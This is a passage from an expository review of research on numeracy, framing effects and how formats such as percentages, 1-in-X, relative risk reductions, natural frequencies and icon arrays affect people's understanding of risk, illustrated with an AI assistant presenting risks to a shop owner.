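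These failures are weaker evidence than they seem because the studies had too few participants to detect the effect reliably. If the true difference in framing is as large as in the replication, a study with the same design and 321 people (the number in Chesney and colleagues' main analysis) would detect it only about 43% of the time, and one with 209 people about 30% of the time. For the bet, the chances are about 73% and 54%. Silverstein and colleagues report in *The Numeric Understanding Measures* that their new scales did predict the classic numeracy effects. Overall, the evidence favours a modest link between low numeracy and stronger attribute framing, which a researcher could easily miss in a sample of a few hundred.

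### A choice and its parts

Rating a student is simpler than approving an action. When the shop owner decides about her records, she chooses between a sure cost and the risk of a much larger one. The best-known experiment on such choices is the Asian Disease Problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same outcomes are described as deaths (400 die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do), most choose the gamble.

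A master's thesis that Peters had supervised found no link between numeracy and framing in problems like this. That puzzled Peters and Levin, because numeracy had mattered for the exam scores, so they had people judge both the whole choice and each option by itself. Of 108 students on an introductory marketing course at the University of Iowa, 53 got five problems described as gains and 55 got the same problems described as losses.

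Each student first rated the five complete choices from 1 (much prefer the certain option) to 7 (much prefer the gamble). Later in the booklet they rated each option separately, from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), and could not look back at their earlier answers. The last column of the table shows how much more the students preferred the gamble when they read about losses.

| Problem | At stake | Certain option saves | Gamble saves on average | Framing effect (points) |
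|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in Sweden | 600 people | 200 | 200 | 1.13 |
| Bankrupt company | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 1.22 |
| Forest fire | 3,600 animals | 1,560 | 1,200 | 1.07 |
| Drought in Spain | 24,000 acres of crops | 5,600 | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| Medical benefits | 12 million people | 2.8 million | 4 million | 0.38 |

The framing effect was clear in three of the five problems. In the other two, where the gamble saved more on average, it was too small to distinguish from chance. After seeing this, Peters and Levin dropped those two problems from most of their analysis. The next table covers only the three with a clear effect, except for its last row, which covers all five.

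| | Less numerate | Highly numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole choice: extra preference for the gamble when described as losses | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Certain option alone: extra attractiveness when described as gains | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| Gamble alone: extra attractiveness when described as losses | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Framing effect on the whole choice that remains after allowing for the ratings of both options | 1.32 | 0.62 |
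| Correlation between the choice that a person's ratings imply and their actual choice | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Framing affected the choice between the certain option and the gamble in both groups, and the difference between the groups (1.29 against 1.00) could be due to chance. The groups differed more in how they rated each option separately. The less numerate liked the certain option much better when it was worded as "200 people will be saved" than as "400 will die", though both describe the same outcome. This resembles the exam result. The highly numerate changed their rating of the certain option only slightly. They tended instead to find the gamble more attractive when it could avoid losses, though that shift was not statistically significant over these three problems.

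The last two rows show how the ratings relate to the choices. Among the highly numerate, students who rated the gamble one point higher leaned 0.43 points further towards it in their choices, and those who rated the certain option one point higher leaned 0.44 points further away from the gamble. Among the less numerate, both figures were close to zero. Two less numerate students whose ratings of each option matched could still differ by about 1.3 points in their choices if one had read about gains and the other about losses. This difference is as large as the group's whole framing effect, so the ratings explained none of it.

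This difference does not show up in the averages alone. Subtracting each group's average rating of the certain option from its average rating of the gamble gives an implied framing effect of about 1.0 points for the less numerate and 0.9 for the highly numerate. In both groups, the average ratings moved with the frame much as the choices did. But among the less numerate, individuals who rated an option highly were hardly more likely than others to choose it.

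Peters and Levin suggest that the less numerate may respond to whichever part of the problem sounds best, such as a sure gain or the possibility of no loss, without fully evaluating each option. Another possible explanation is that they evaluate both options but don't combine the evaluations when they choose. Keeping several figures in mind takes working memory, and pilot data suggested that highly numerate people have somewhat more of it. Unreliable ratings are a less convincing explanation, because when students also rated the certain option expressed as a fraction instead of a count, the two ratings correlated about equally in both numeracy groups (0.58 and 0.60).

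The claim in the paper's abstract that the ratings "almost completely" accounted for the highly numerate students' choices is too strong. On average, 0.62 of their 1.00-point framing effect remained after the researchers controlled for the ratings. The claim fits the disease problem, where about 0.2 of 0.65 points remained, but not the bankrupt-company problem, where about 1.1 of 1.4 points remained.

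Another weakness is that everyone made the whole choices before giving the ratings, so the ratings cannot have caused the choices. Highly numerate students may have remembered their choices better and rated the options to match, a possibility that Peters and Levin raise. The study also gave students the easy eleven-question test, so even the "less numerate" group answered 5 to 9 questions correctly, compared with 10 or 11 in the "highly numerate" group.

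### Whether numeracy is the cause

All the comparisons so far have been between people who already differed in numeracy, and such people differ in other ways too. General intelligence is the obvious alternative explanation. In the exam study, Peters and colleagues therefore controlled for self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, and the less numerate still showed a stronger framing effect. Peters and Levin controlled for scores on the ACT, a similar test, and on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. In a separate analysis, they controlled for university grades. Neither analysis substantially changed their results.

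Such controls remove only part of the influence of intelligence, because an admission score measures it imperfectly. Suppose that numeracy has no effect on resistance to framing, and that intelligence correlates 0.5 with numeracy and 0.4 with resistance. Numeracy and resistance will then correlate 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Controlling for intelligence itself would reduce that correlation to zero, but controlling for a test score that correlates 0.7 with intelligence would leave a correlation of about 0.11. In a large sample, this would look like an effect of numeracy "over and above" intelligence.

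In 2009 Valerie Reyna and colleagues reviewed the research on numeracy and health and found that people with low numeracy were more susceptible to mood, framing and ratio bias. They also criticized much of the research for lacking a tested theory of numeracy. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* describes several competing theories. According to one, numerate people get more precise feelings from numbers. According to another, they are better at using reasoning to override feelings and intuitions. According to a third, skilled decision theory, they think longer about risks and so understand them better.

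Reyna and Brainerd's *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making* applies Reyna's own account, fuzzy-trace theory, to numeracy. According to this theory, people store both exact figures and their gist, or basic meaning, and often decide by the gist. When the disease problem is described as gains, its gist is a choice between saving some people for certain and perhaps saving nobody. When it is described as losses, the gist is a choice between some people dying for certain and perhaps nobody dying. The gain description favours the certain option and the loss description favours the gamble, whether or not the reader can work out the averages. This would explain why even the highly numerate students in Iowa showed a framing effect.

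The overriding theory can't easily explain the result for the bet with the small loss. If numerate people were simply better at setting feelings aside, they should be less likely than others to find the worse bet attractive. The theory of precise feelings predicts the actual result. But no single theory has to explain every task, and a person could both get clearer feelings from numbers and be better at checking them.

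To test causation directly, researchers have to change people's numeracy and see whether their judgments change. Chesney and colleagues tried this by randomly assigning people to online training in either approximate arithmetic or a memory task, in six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes on separate days. In the arithmetic sessions, groups of dots or written numbers moved behind a grey square or out from it, and people quickly estimated the sum or difference. In the memory sessions, they repeated sequences of squares on a grid. The researchers told both groups that the training would practise maths-related skills, so that their expectations would be similar.

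Afterwards, people who had practised arithmetic answered about 3.9 of 7 numeracy questions correctly, compared with 3.4 for the memory group. They did not improve more than the memory group on a ten-minute test of addition and subtraction, or in their ratings of their own skill.

The training also seems to have made judgments of risk more consistent. People estimated the chance that someone would steal something from them, that someone would break into their home and steal something, and that nobody would steal anything, over one year and over five. Their answers were inconsistent if, for example, they rated theft as less likely over five years than over one, or burglary as more likely than theft of any kind. When the researchers scored each answer as either consistent or inconsistent, the average inconsistency was 0.33 after arithmetic training and 0.42 after memory training. A difference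 at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the training had no effect (p = 0.070).

A second scoring method gave stronger evidence (p = 0.021). However, the paper reports averages for it of 0.17 after arithmetic training and 0.12 after memory training, which would mean that arithmetic training made people less consistent. This contradicts the text, so the paper presumably contains a misprint.

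The researchers also argue that the training made judgments more consistent by improving numeracy. People with higher numeracy scores after training were more consistent, and the training's effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took those scores into account. However, the scores accounted for only about a third of the effect, and the researchers had randomly assigned the training, not the resulting numeracy. Practising arithmetic might also have made people more careful, which could have raised both their numeracy scores and their consistency. People took the numeracy test only once, after judging the risks, so the researchers couldn't measure how much each person had improved.

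Chesney and colleagues describe a second experiment, in which psychology students took a nine-week statistics course. An exercise designed to make the course less threatening raised the students' numeracy scores and affected their health and financial outcomes. This result also supports a causal role for numeracy, though making maths less threatening could have changed more than numeracy.

Neither experiment settles whether numeracy protects people from framing. Chesney and colleagues had planned to test this, but numeracy was unrelated to framing in their sample, so they had no link to explain. The best-supported causal claim is only that practice with numbers can make estimates of risk more consistent with one another.

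### What "draws more on affect" means

Two further studies suggest that when less numerate people make little use of a number, they rely more on the accompanying story or on their mood. In one, which Peters summarises, 58 people, nearly all graduate students, read simulated intelligence reports that put the probability of a terrorist attack at 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate readers' own estimates hardly changed with the stated probability, and depended more on how they perceived the evidence in the accompanying story. In the other, which Peters and Levin describe, people judged how attractive a hospital was. The numbers about the hospital influenced the highly numerate, while the less numerate seemed to rely on their current mood.

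Mood is a feeling, but a story can persuade someone without stirring any emotion. In the exam study, the researchers inferred feelings from people's ratings, but someone might rate "26% incorrect" poorly just because "incorrect" suggests failure. The claim that less numerate people draw more on affect is therefore partly an interpretation. In the studies, they gave more weight, on average, to things other than the number. This doesn't mean that they are more emotional in general or that they failed to understand the number. Peters and Levin point out that everyone may know that 200 is a third of 600 without using that fact in a decision.

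The phrase also doesn't mean that highly numerate people judge without feelings. The researchers' explanation of the bet is that highly numerate people had a feeling because they understood the numbers. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, an assistant that mentions a trivial fee next to a large saving could make the offer more attractive to a highly numerate shop owner than to others. Her test score would not show that she was safe from such effects, or from someone who used them to steer her.

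Peters and Levin suggest giving less numerate people figures that are easier to evaluate and encouraging highly numerate people to think harder about each option, but their experiment tested neither remedy. An AI assistant could take a simpler approach and tell every user that 3 of every 100 shops lose their records each year and 97 keep them. This idea is also only an inference, drawn from the explanation that numerate people convert one description into the other themselves. The assistant would not have to guess who needs the second description. Some feeling would remain, since icon arrays and other pictures can evoke feelings too.

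## Which numerical formats are understood best

The sentence "each year, 3 of every 100 shops lose their records" gives the risk as a rate with a fixed denominator. The assistant could also write 3% or 1 in 33. Health researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing formats like these, and Jessica Ancker, Brian Zikmund-Fisher, Natalie Benda and others sorted them in the Making Numbers Meaningful review, a series of articles that began to appear in 2025. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) covers the part on probabilities, with 1,119 findings from 316 papers published up to 2020.

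The review covered only health information for patients or other members of the public, so applying its findings to an AI assistant is an extrapolation.

### How the reviewers sorted and graded the evidence

Experiments that compare the same formats can measure different outcomes, such as how well people remember a figure or how much it worries them. The reviewers therefore recorded the task, the formats and the measured outcome for every result. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) give the example of a study that compares percentages, icon arrays and bar charts on three outcomes: recall, the ability to spot the best treatment, and the choice of treatment. Such a study yields nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each outcome.

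People may need to take in a single probability, such as 3%, judge the difference between 3% and 2%, follow a trend, or weigh several risks and benefits together. Some outcomes measure understanding, such as whether people can pick out the larger of two risks or calculate with them. Others measure how large a risk seems to people or what they intend to do about it.

Two reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, considering such things as the sample size, the statistics and the fairness of the comparison. They counted 7 or more as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate. They then graded each group of comparable findings:

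| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | Highly consistent findings, at least some of them of high credibility |
| Moderate | Highly consistent findings of moderate credibility, or less consistent ones that include some of high credibility |
| Weak | Less consistent findings of moderate credibility, or a single finding of high credibility |
| Insufficient | Significant results in opposite directions, a single finding of moderate credibility, or only findings of low credibility |

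These grades don't measure the size of an effect. Consistency depends on how many findings were statistically significant and in which direction, so two very large studies could get a strong grade for a tiny benefit. A real benefit can also get a poor grade if the studies are small. If four studies each have a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, there is a 69% chance (11/16) that no more than half of them will.

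Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose. Relative differences make a treatment seem more effective and make people more willing to have it, but people calculate more accurately from absolute risks. Someone running a vaccination campaign might want that extra willingness. An assistant that needs the shop owner's informed approval should favor formats that improve her understanding and be wary of those that only make her more willing to approve.

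### Percentages or rates

Neither percentages nor rates with a fixed denominator are understood better overall. The grades in the next table come from three articles in the series. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* and *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cover single probabilities. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers differences. Some groups of findings also include other numerical formats, such as 1-in-X.

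| What people did | Result | Grade (findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Found or remembered a single probability | Conflicting | Insufficient (6) |
| Calculated with a single probability | Conflicting | Insufficient (11) |
| Judged how large a risk seemed | No difference | Strong (6) |
| Answered questions about a difference | Percentages better | Weak (1) |
| Picked out the largest difference | Rates better | Weak (2) |
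| Calculated a difference | Rates better | Strong (5) |

The most credible study of how well people understand these formats is a large one by Woloshin and Schwartz. They showed people a drug facts box, a table of a medicine's benefits and side effects. Some people saw percentages, some saw rates with either fixed or varying denominators, and some saw both percentages and rates. Those who saw only percentages did best, both on single risks and on differences. Writing "3% (30 in 1,000)" to suit everyone may therefore be worse than writing "3%" alone.

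Smaller studies disagree about single probabilities. Sinayev and colleagues also found an advantage for percentages, but Ruiz and colleagues found that participants remembered rates slightly better, and Henneman and colleagues found no difference in recall.

For calculating a difference, four highly credible findings favour rates, and one from a small study shows no advantage for either format. One of the four comes from the 1997 mammography study that introduced the three-question numeracy test. Rates may work better because percentages make the answer ambiguous. The difference between 25 in 100 and 5 in 100 is clearly 20 in 100, but a fall from 25% to 5% can be described as either 20 percentage points or a relative fall of 80%.

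Whether people do better with rates or percentages depends on the calculation. Cuite and colleagues tested several kinds of calculation in one paper and found that people did better with rates when working on a difference, but better with percentages when working on a single probability. The other studies used calculations ranging from simple subtraction to converting a percentage to a rate per 1,000, which may explain much of the conflict in the findings.

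Benda and colleagues advise writers to do the arithmetic for readers whenever they can. A printed leaflet can't anticipate every reader's question, but an assistant could tell the shop owner that the change would spare 10 in 1,000 shops a loss each year. The strongest evidence in favour of rates would then be less relevant to her.

In the study of the patient James Jones, less numerate people saw less risk in "10%" than in "10 of every 100". The reviewers' "no difference" result for how large a risk seems is based on six comparisons of these formats. In five, people's ratings of probability did not differ significantly. The sixth found a difference, but its researchers had also changed the layout, putting the rates in text and the percentages in a table. All six compared average ratings across everyone in the sample. If only the less numerate half responded to the format, the average effect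 would be half as large as theirs and harder to detect. The results therefore make a large effect on the general public unlikely, but there could still be one among people with low numeracy.

### The 1-in-X format

The main argument against the 1-in-X format is that it makes risks seem larger. In 16 of 22 findings, people judged the same probability to be larger or more worrying in this format than in another. The other six showed no significant effect. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong, although Sirota and colleagues found the effect in two experiments in one paper but not in three others. There is also moderate to strong evidence that the format affects what people do or intend to do.

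Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker describe the perceptions as "inflated", although the reviewers didn't assess accuracy here. People give similar ratings to percentages and rates, however, so 1-in-X is the exception. If the shop owner reacts as the patients did, "1 in 33" will worry her more than "3%" or "30 in 1,000".

The 1-in-X format may also make risks harder to compare, because the number after "in" rises as the risk falls, but Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as weak. In two highly credible findings, people identified the larger of two probabilities more often from rates with the same denominator than from 1-in-X figures. But Pighin and colleagues and Cuite and colleagues found no overall difference in people's ability to compare risks in these two formats, and Cuite and colleagues found that people compared risks better with 1-in-X than with percentages. The editorial's unqualified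 statement that 1-in-X makes comparison difficult is therefore too strong.

### Equal and unequal denominators

Suppose the assistant reports that 16 of the 800 shops that made a change lost records, compared with 3 of the 100 that did not make it. The risk was 16 ÷ 800 = 2% with the change and 3 ÷ 100 = 3% without it, but someone who looks only at the 16 and the 3 will think the change is dangerous. Writing the risks as 20 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000 prevents this mistake.

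Four findings of moderate to high credibility show that people calculate more accurately when the treated and untreated groups are the same size. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong, but three of the four findings come from Garcia-Retamero and her colleagues, so replications by other teams would make the conclusion more secure.

There is less evidence on simpler tasks. Stone and colleagues found that people were best at ranking events from least to most common when all the rates had the same denominator, and did poorly when the denominators differed. This is a single finding of moderate credibility, so the evidence counts as insufficient. Nagle and colleagues provide weak evidence that people compare probabilities best when all are in the same format. An assistant that wrote the present risk as "1 in 33" and the future risk as "2%" would be mixing formats, and would probably also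 make the present risk look worse.

It is less clear which common denominator to choose. In a small sample, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic found that people remembered figures out of 100 or 1,000 better than figures out of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the large denominators. In a more credible experiment, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found that people worried less about rare side effects when the rates were out of 100 than when they were out of 1,000. "3 in 100" could therefore feel less serious to the shop owner than "30 in 1,000", but a second experiment found no such difference.

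### Relative and absolute differences

The relative difference has the clearest effect on what people want to do. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found 17 comparisons between a relative risk reduction and absolute figures. People were more inclined to act when they saw the relative reduction in 14 of them, and the other three showed no significant effect. Two further findings show that the relative reduction makes a treatment seem more effective. Both results are graded as strong.

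The effect also appeared when the relative reduction accompanied other statistics, so giving both kinds of figure does not solve the problem. In one highly credible finding, people who already had the risks before and after treatment judged the treatment more effective if they also read the relative reduction. By analogy, telling the shop owner that "the risk falls from 3% to 2%, a third lower" would give her full information and still make the change look better than "from 3% to 2%" alone.

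Absolute figures are better for working out the size of a benefit. To find the absolute difference between 10% and 5%, people only need to subtract. If they read that a treatment halves a 10% risk, they first have to work out half of 10%. People gave more correct answers with the pair of percentages in the 1997 mammography study and in a comparison of people in Germany and Spain. Benda and colleagues grade this evidence as weak.

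Weak evidence favours relative differences for helping people choose the most effective of several treatments. Sheridan and colleagues found that people chose the treatment with the largest benefit more often when shown relative risk reductions than when shown absolute risk reductions, numbers needed to treat, or all three together. Perneger and Agoritsas found that a relative risk reduction alone also worked better than pairs of percentages. This makes sense when the baseline risk is the same for every treatment, because the largest relative reduction is then also the largest absolute reduction.

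Relative risk reductions can mislead people when the starting risks differ. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, while cutting a 20% risk by a quarter removes five. If an assistant described two repairs to a shop's software only as "50% lower" and "25% lower" risk, the owner might fix the smaller problem first.

The number needed to treat has little to recommend it. In Sheridan and colleagues' study, people calculated less accurately when they saw it, either alone or with other figures. There is also strong evidence, from six of seven findings, that it makes people less willing to act than most other formats do, though that alone would not count against it, since the other formats might make people too willing. Telling the shop owner that "100 shops would have to make the change to prevent one loss a year" would be correct, but she might need help to understand it.

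Wording also matters when an action raises a risk. The assistant could say that the chance of a fault will rise from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100, or that 3 more shops in 100 will have a fault on top of the usual 10. In two experiments on side effects, people worried less about the additional risk with the second wording. The evidence for this effect is moderate. An assistant could at least use the same wording for every action, rather than saving the less worrying one for the actions it recommends.

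### Decimals, ranges and order

More precise figures can be harder to remember. In a large study by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole percentage, and their recall got worse with each decimal place up to three. Another highly credible finding is that people judged a risk to be larger when it had more digits, though the effect did not grow steadily as digits were added. Both results have a weak grade because each rests on a single finding.

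However, rounding can hide differences that matter. If the change lowered the shop owner's risk from 0.4% to 0.3%, rounding to whole percentages would turn both into 0%. The assistant could avoid decimals by writing 4 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000.

An honest estimate may also need a range, such as 2% to 4%. Weak evidence suggests that people answer questions less accurately from ranges than from single figures. But in the most credible of these findings, people who saw a range had to report its highest value, which is a different task from reading a single number. This finding is therefore little evidence about whether a range would prevent the shop owner from understanding the risk, and leaving out the range could make an uncertain estimate look certain.

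The order of information may also matter. Ubel and colleagues found that people were better at identifying the larger or smaller chance of harm when they read about the benefits first, but this order also made side effects seem more likely and more worrying. Individual figures may be easier to find in tables than in running text. The evidence on both points is weak.

### Natural frequencies

The shop owner may need natural frequencies when a decision depends on a conditional probability. Suppose her software screens orders for fraud, and the assistant asks for permission to cancel an order that the software has flagged. In this invented case, 1% of orders are fraudulent. The software flags 80% of fraudulent orders and 10% of genuine ones. The probability that a flagged order is fraudulent is

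(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.5%.

Natural frequencies present the same problem as counts of orders:

```
1,000 orders
├── 10 fraudulent
│   ├── 8 flagged
│   └── 2 not flagged
└── 990 genuine
    ├── 99 flagged
    └── 891 not flagged
```

The software flags 8 + 99 = 107 orders, and 8 of them are fraudulent, which again gives 7.5%. If the owner approved every such cancellation, more than nine in ten would affect a genuine customer. Someone who had read only that the software catches 80% of fraud might have expected most of the flagged orders to be fraudulent.

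The counts are easier to use because they already reflect how rare fraud is. With ordinary rates, such as "10 in 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and the software flags 800 in 1,000 fraudulent orders and 100 in 1,000 genuine ones", the reader still has to do all the multiplication, even though the denominator is the same throughout. The reviewers therefore don't count ordinary rates as natural frequencies. Treating them as such had made the research seem more contradictory than it was.

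The first articles in the Making Numbers Meaningful series contain no grade for natural frequencies because the team was still preparing its article on such problems. The broadest evidence here comes from *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) that McDowell and Jacobs (2016) presented at a conference. They analysed 90 effects from 30 papers and found that people solved these problems better, on average, with natural frequencies than with conditional probabilities.

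The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both versions came with a picture, and also with a "short menu", which gives the reader figures that are already combined. In the fraud problem, the reader would be told that 0.8% of all orders are both fraudulent and flagged and that 10.7% of all orders are flagged. Only one division then remains, even with percentages, so the smaller advantage suggests that natural frequencies help partly by saving steps. The advantage also shrank when the answer to a frequency problem had to be in the same format as the problem, although one might expect this to make the task easier.

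Many people had trouble even with natural frequencies. The assistant could give the shop owner the answer directly: "Of every 107 orders the software flags, 8 are fraudulent." It could add the full counts for anyone who wants to check.

### Whether people with low numeracy gain more

These results don't show which numerical formats narrow the comprehension gap. Benda and colleagues did not analyse their findings by numeracy because too few comparable articles had divided their results in the same way. McDowell and Jacobs recorded numeracy as a possible influence on how much natural frequencies help, but their conference abstract gives no result for it. Numeracy may still have made a difference, since the abstract mentions only some of the influences they examined.

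A format's average benefit doesn't show whether it narrows the gap between people with high and low numeracy. If half of a sample has low numeracy and a new format raises correct answers by 10 percentage points overall, the gap may stay the same because both groups gained equally, shrink by 20 points because only the less numerate gained, or grow by 20 points because only the highly numerate did.

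Some of the underlying studies did consider numeracy. One, by Bodemer, Meder and Gigerenzer, includes the phrase "presentation format and numeracy matter" in its title and supplied two of the four highly credible findings in favour of rates for calculating differences. Such studies are hard to combine, however, because they may use different numeracy tests and different cutoffs between low and high numeracy.

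### The 2021 recommendations for decision aids

The International Patient Decision Aids Standards Collaboration published advice on presenting probabilities in 2021, in two articles with 35 recommendations. For one of them, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues assembled nine experts from five countries and followed the method of a 2013 review. There was so much research that they limited themselves to a narrative review of selected topics. Trevena and colleagues had already advised in 2013 that the choice of format should depend on the task.

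Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues later compared the 35 recommendations with the grades from Making Numbers Meaningful. No finding contradicted a recommendation. For numerical formats, they found strong support for using consistent denominators and for avoiding 1-in-X formats and relative differences where these could exaggerate a risk or a benefit. Some of the advice on pictures and words also had strong support. The evidence was weaker for putting a figure in context or labeling it as good or bad.

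The evidence for recommendations about numerical formats is stronger for some effects than for others. Strong evidence that the 1-in-X format makes risks seem larger supports the advice against using it, but the evidence that it makes risks harder to compare is weak. Equal denominators clearly help people calculate, but there is not enough evidence that they help people rank risks.

The two projects also did not reach their shared conclusions fully independently. Zikmund-Fisher was one of the nine experts behind the 2021 article and later one of the reviewers who graded the evidence, and both groups drew on the same field of research. The later project's main contribution is to show which recommendations rest on several comparable experiments and which on only one or two.

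## What pictures and words add

When groups differ in size, as with 16 losses in 800 shops and 3 in 100, the shop owner has to divide before she can compare the risks. An icon array reduces this arithmetic by showing the affected and unaffected cases together. Probability words such as "rare" also spare her the arithmetic, but they omit the number.

### How an icon array works

Someone who compares the 16 with the 3 is showing what psychologists call denominator neglect, which means paying too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the size of the group. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated a cancer as more likely to kill if it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than if it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice the first.

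According to Reyna and Brainerd, ratios are confusing because the affected cases are also part of the whole group, so people have to think of them in two ways at once. An icon array separates the cases from the group, so the reader can see the proportion without calculating it.

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested this in 2009 with national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. Participants read about Estatin, an invented drug that lowers cholesterol and halves the risk of dying from a heart attack. In one version, 80 of the 800 patients who did not take the drug died, compared with 5 of the 100 who did. Half of the participants also saw icon arrays with one circle for each patient. In the smaller version below, each circle stands for five patients:

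```
Without the drug          With the drug

○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○●
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●
```

Participants then estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die without the drug and how many with it. The correct answers were 100 and 50. The researchers calculated the reduction in risk implied by each pair of answers and counted it as correct only if it was exactly 50%. An answer of 80 and 5, for example, would imply a reduction of (80 − 5) ÷ 80, or 94%.

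With numbers alone, 71% of people with low numeracy overestimated the benefit in this version, compared with 25% of people with high numeracy. In another version, the larger group took the drug, and 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients died. Comparing 40 with 10 makes the drug look harmful, and 67% of people with low numeracy and 19% of those with high numeracy underestimated the benefit. The direction of the errors depended on which group was larger, as expected from denominator neglect.

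Icon arrays reduced the errors in both numeracy groups:

| Wrong estimates | Low numeracy | High numeracy | Comprehension gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, numbers alone | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Unequal groups, numbers and icon arrays | 42% | 15% | 27 points |
| Equal groups, numbers alone | 56% | 6% | 50 points |

The first two rows combine both versions with unequal groups. Adding the arrays cut the 48-point gap between people of low and high numeracy by 21 points, but both groups reduced their errors by about the same proportion (43% and 42%). The less numerate gained more in percentage points because they had been making far more errors. This difference still matters in practice, since the arrays prevented 32 wrong estimates per 100 people with low numeracy and 11 per 100 with high numeracy.

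Equal group sizes helped people with low and high numeracy by about 20 points each, so the gap between them barely changed. People with low numeracy made fewer errors with icon arrays and unequal group sizes than with numbers alone and equal group sizes, and the reverse was true for people with high numeracy. An assistant could use both equal group sizes and an icon array for the shop owner.

Arrays also helped people reading in a second language. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami gave similar problems to 96 Polish immigrants in the United Kingdom, some in Polish and some in English. Denominator neglect was more common in English, and the arrays improved accuracy more in English than in Polish. The researchers suggest that people reading in English ignored the text and relied on the picture.

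### Why other experiments found a different pattern

Other experiments found different relationships between numeracy and the effect of a picture. In *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, 127 people judged whether each of three fertilisers made an exotic plant bloom. Everyone first read how many plants did and did not bloom with each fertiliser and without it. They then saw the same four counts again, either in a table or in a bar graph where each bar represented a whole group, divided into plants that bloomed and those that did not.

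In every problem, 120 of 150 plants (80%) bloomed without the fertiliser, but only 70% bloomed with it. In the medium-difficulty problem, that 70% was 140 of 200 plants, so someone who compared 140 with 120 would conclude that the fertiliser helped. Participants rated its effect from −10 (strongly negative) to +10 (strongly positive), and the correct answer was always −1.

| Problem | Average rating with table | Average rating with bar graph |
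|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.98 | −0.61 |
| Medium | −0.08 | −1.24 |
| Easy | −3.97 | −2.47 |

Average ratings were closer to −1 with the bar graph in all three problems, although the difference in the medium problem narrowly missed statistical significance. Many individual ratings were still far from −1, and in the hard problem, ratings with the graph had a standard deviation of 3.66 points.

More numerate people gave more accurate ratings, but the researchers found no sign that the graph helped one numeracy group more than the other. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which icon arrays were especially useful to people with low numeracy. The groups in that experiment were equal in size, which made the proportions easier to compare. But the Estatin groups were also unequal, and the less numerate still gained more percentage points, so group size can't fully explain the difference.

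A more likely reason is that the fertiliser study had few people with low numeracy. Its participants averaged 9.67 out of 11 on the numeracy test, 45% had full marks, and half had a postgraduate degree. It also had only about 63 people for each format. If numeracy and ratings correlated at −0.30 among people who saw the table, the correlation among those who saw the graph would have had to be zero for the difference to be statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that graphs help everyone equally.

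In *Effect of risk communication formats on risk perception depending on numeracy*, Keller and Siegrist (2009) had 266 women rate how risky the results of prenatal tests and colon cancer tests seemed. The results showed a high or low risk, presented in the 1-in-X format, as a pictogram, or on the Paling Perspective Scale, which places a risk on a line running from very rare events to near-certain ones.

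Highly numerate women rated the low risk as lower than the high risk only when they saw the Paling scale. The researchers found no difference between less numerate women's ratings of the two risks in any format. The Paling scale may therefore have widened the gap between the groups by helping only the highly numerate.

| | Estatin | Fertilisers | Medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,047 people in national samples | 127 people, mostly from social media | Random sample of 266 women |
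| Comparison | Numbers with or without icon arrays | Table or bar graph | 1-in-X, pictogram or Paling scale |
| Outcome | Exact size of a benefit | Direction and strength of an effect | How risky a result seemed |
| Role of numeracy | Less numerate gained more points | No difference found | Only the highly numerate told the risks apart, and only on the Paling scale |

A rating of how risky something seems has no correct value, so the third study can show whether people told two risks apart but not whether they understood either one. The Estatin experiment is the best guide to comprehension among people with low numeracy, because it had a large and varied sample and asked a question with a correct answer. However, its strict scoring gave no credit to people who understood the benefit only roughly.

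### When pictures mislead or fail to help

Pictures help less when readers have trouble understanding graphs. Okan and colleagues gave 168 people similar drug problems, this time with a risk reduction of 80%, and measured their graph literacy with a 13-question test. Icon arrays raised the share of correct estimates from 48% to 64% among people with low graph literacy and from 51% to 87% among those with high graph literacy.

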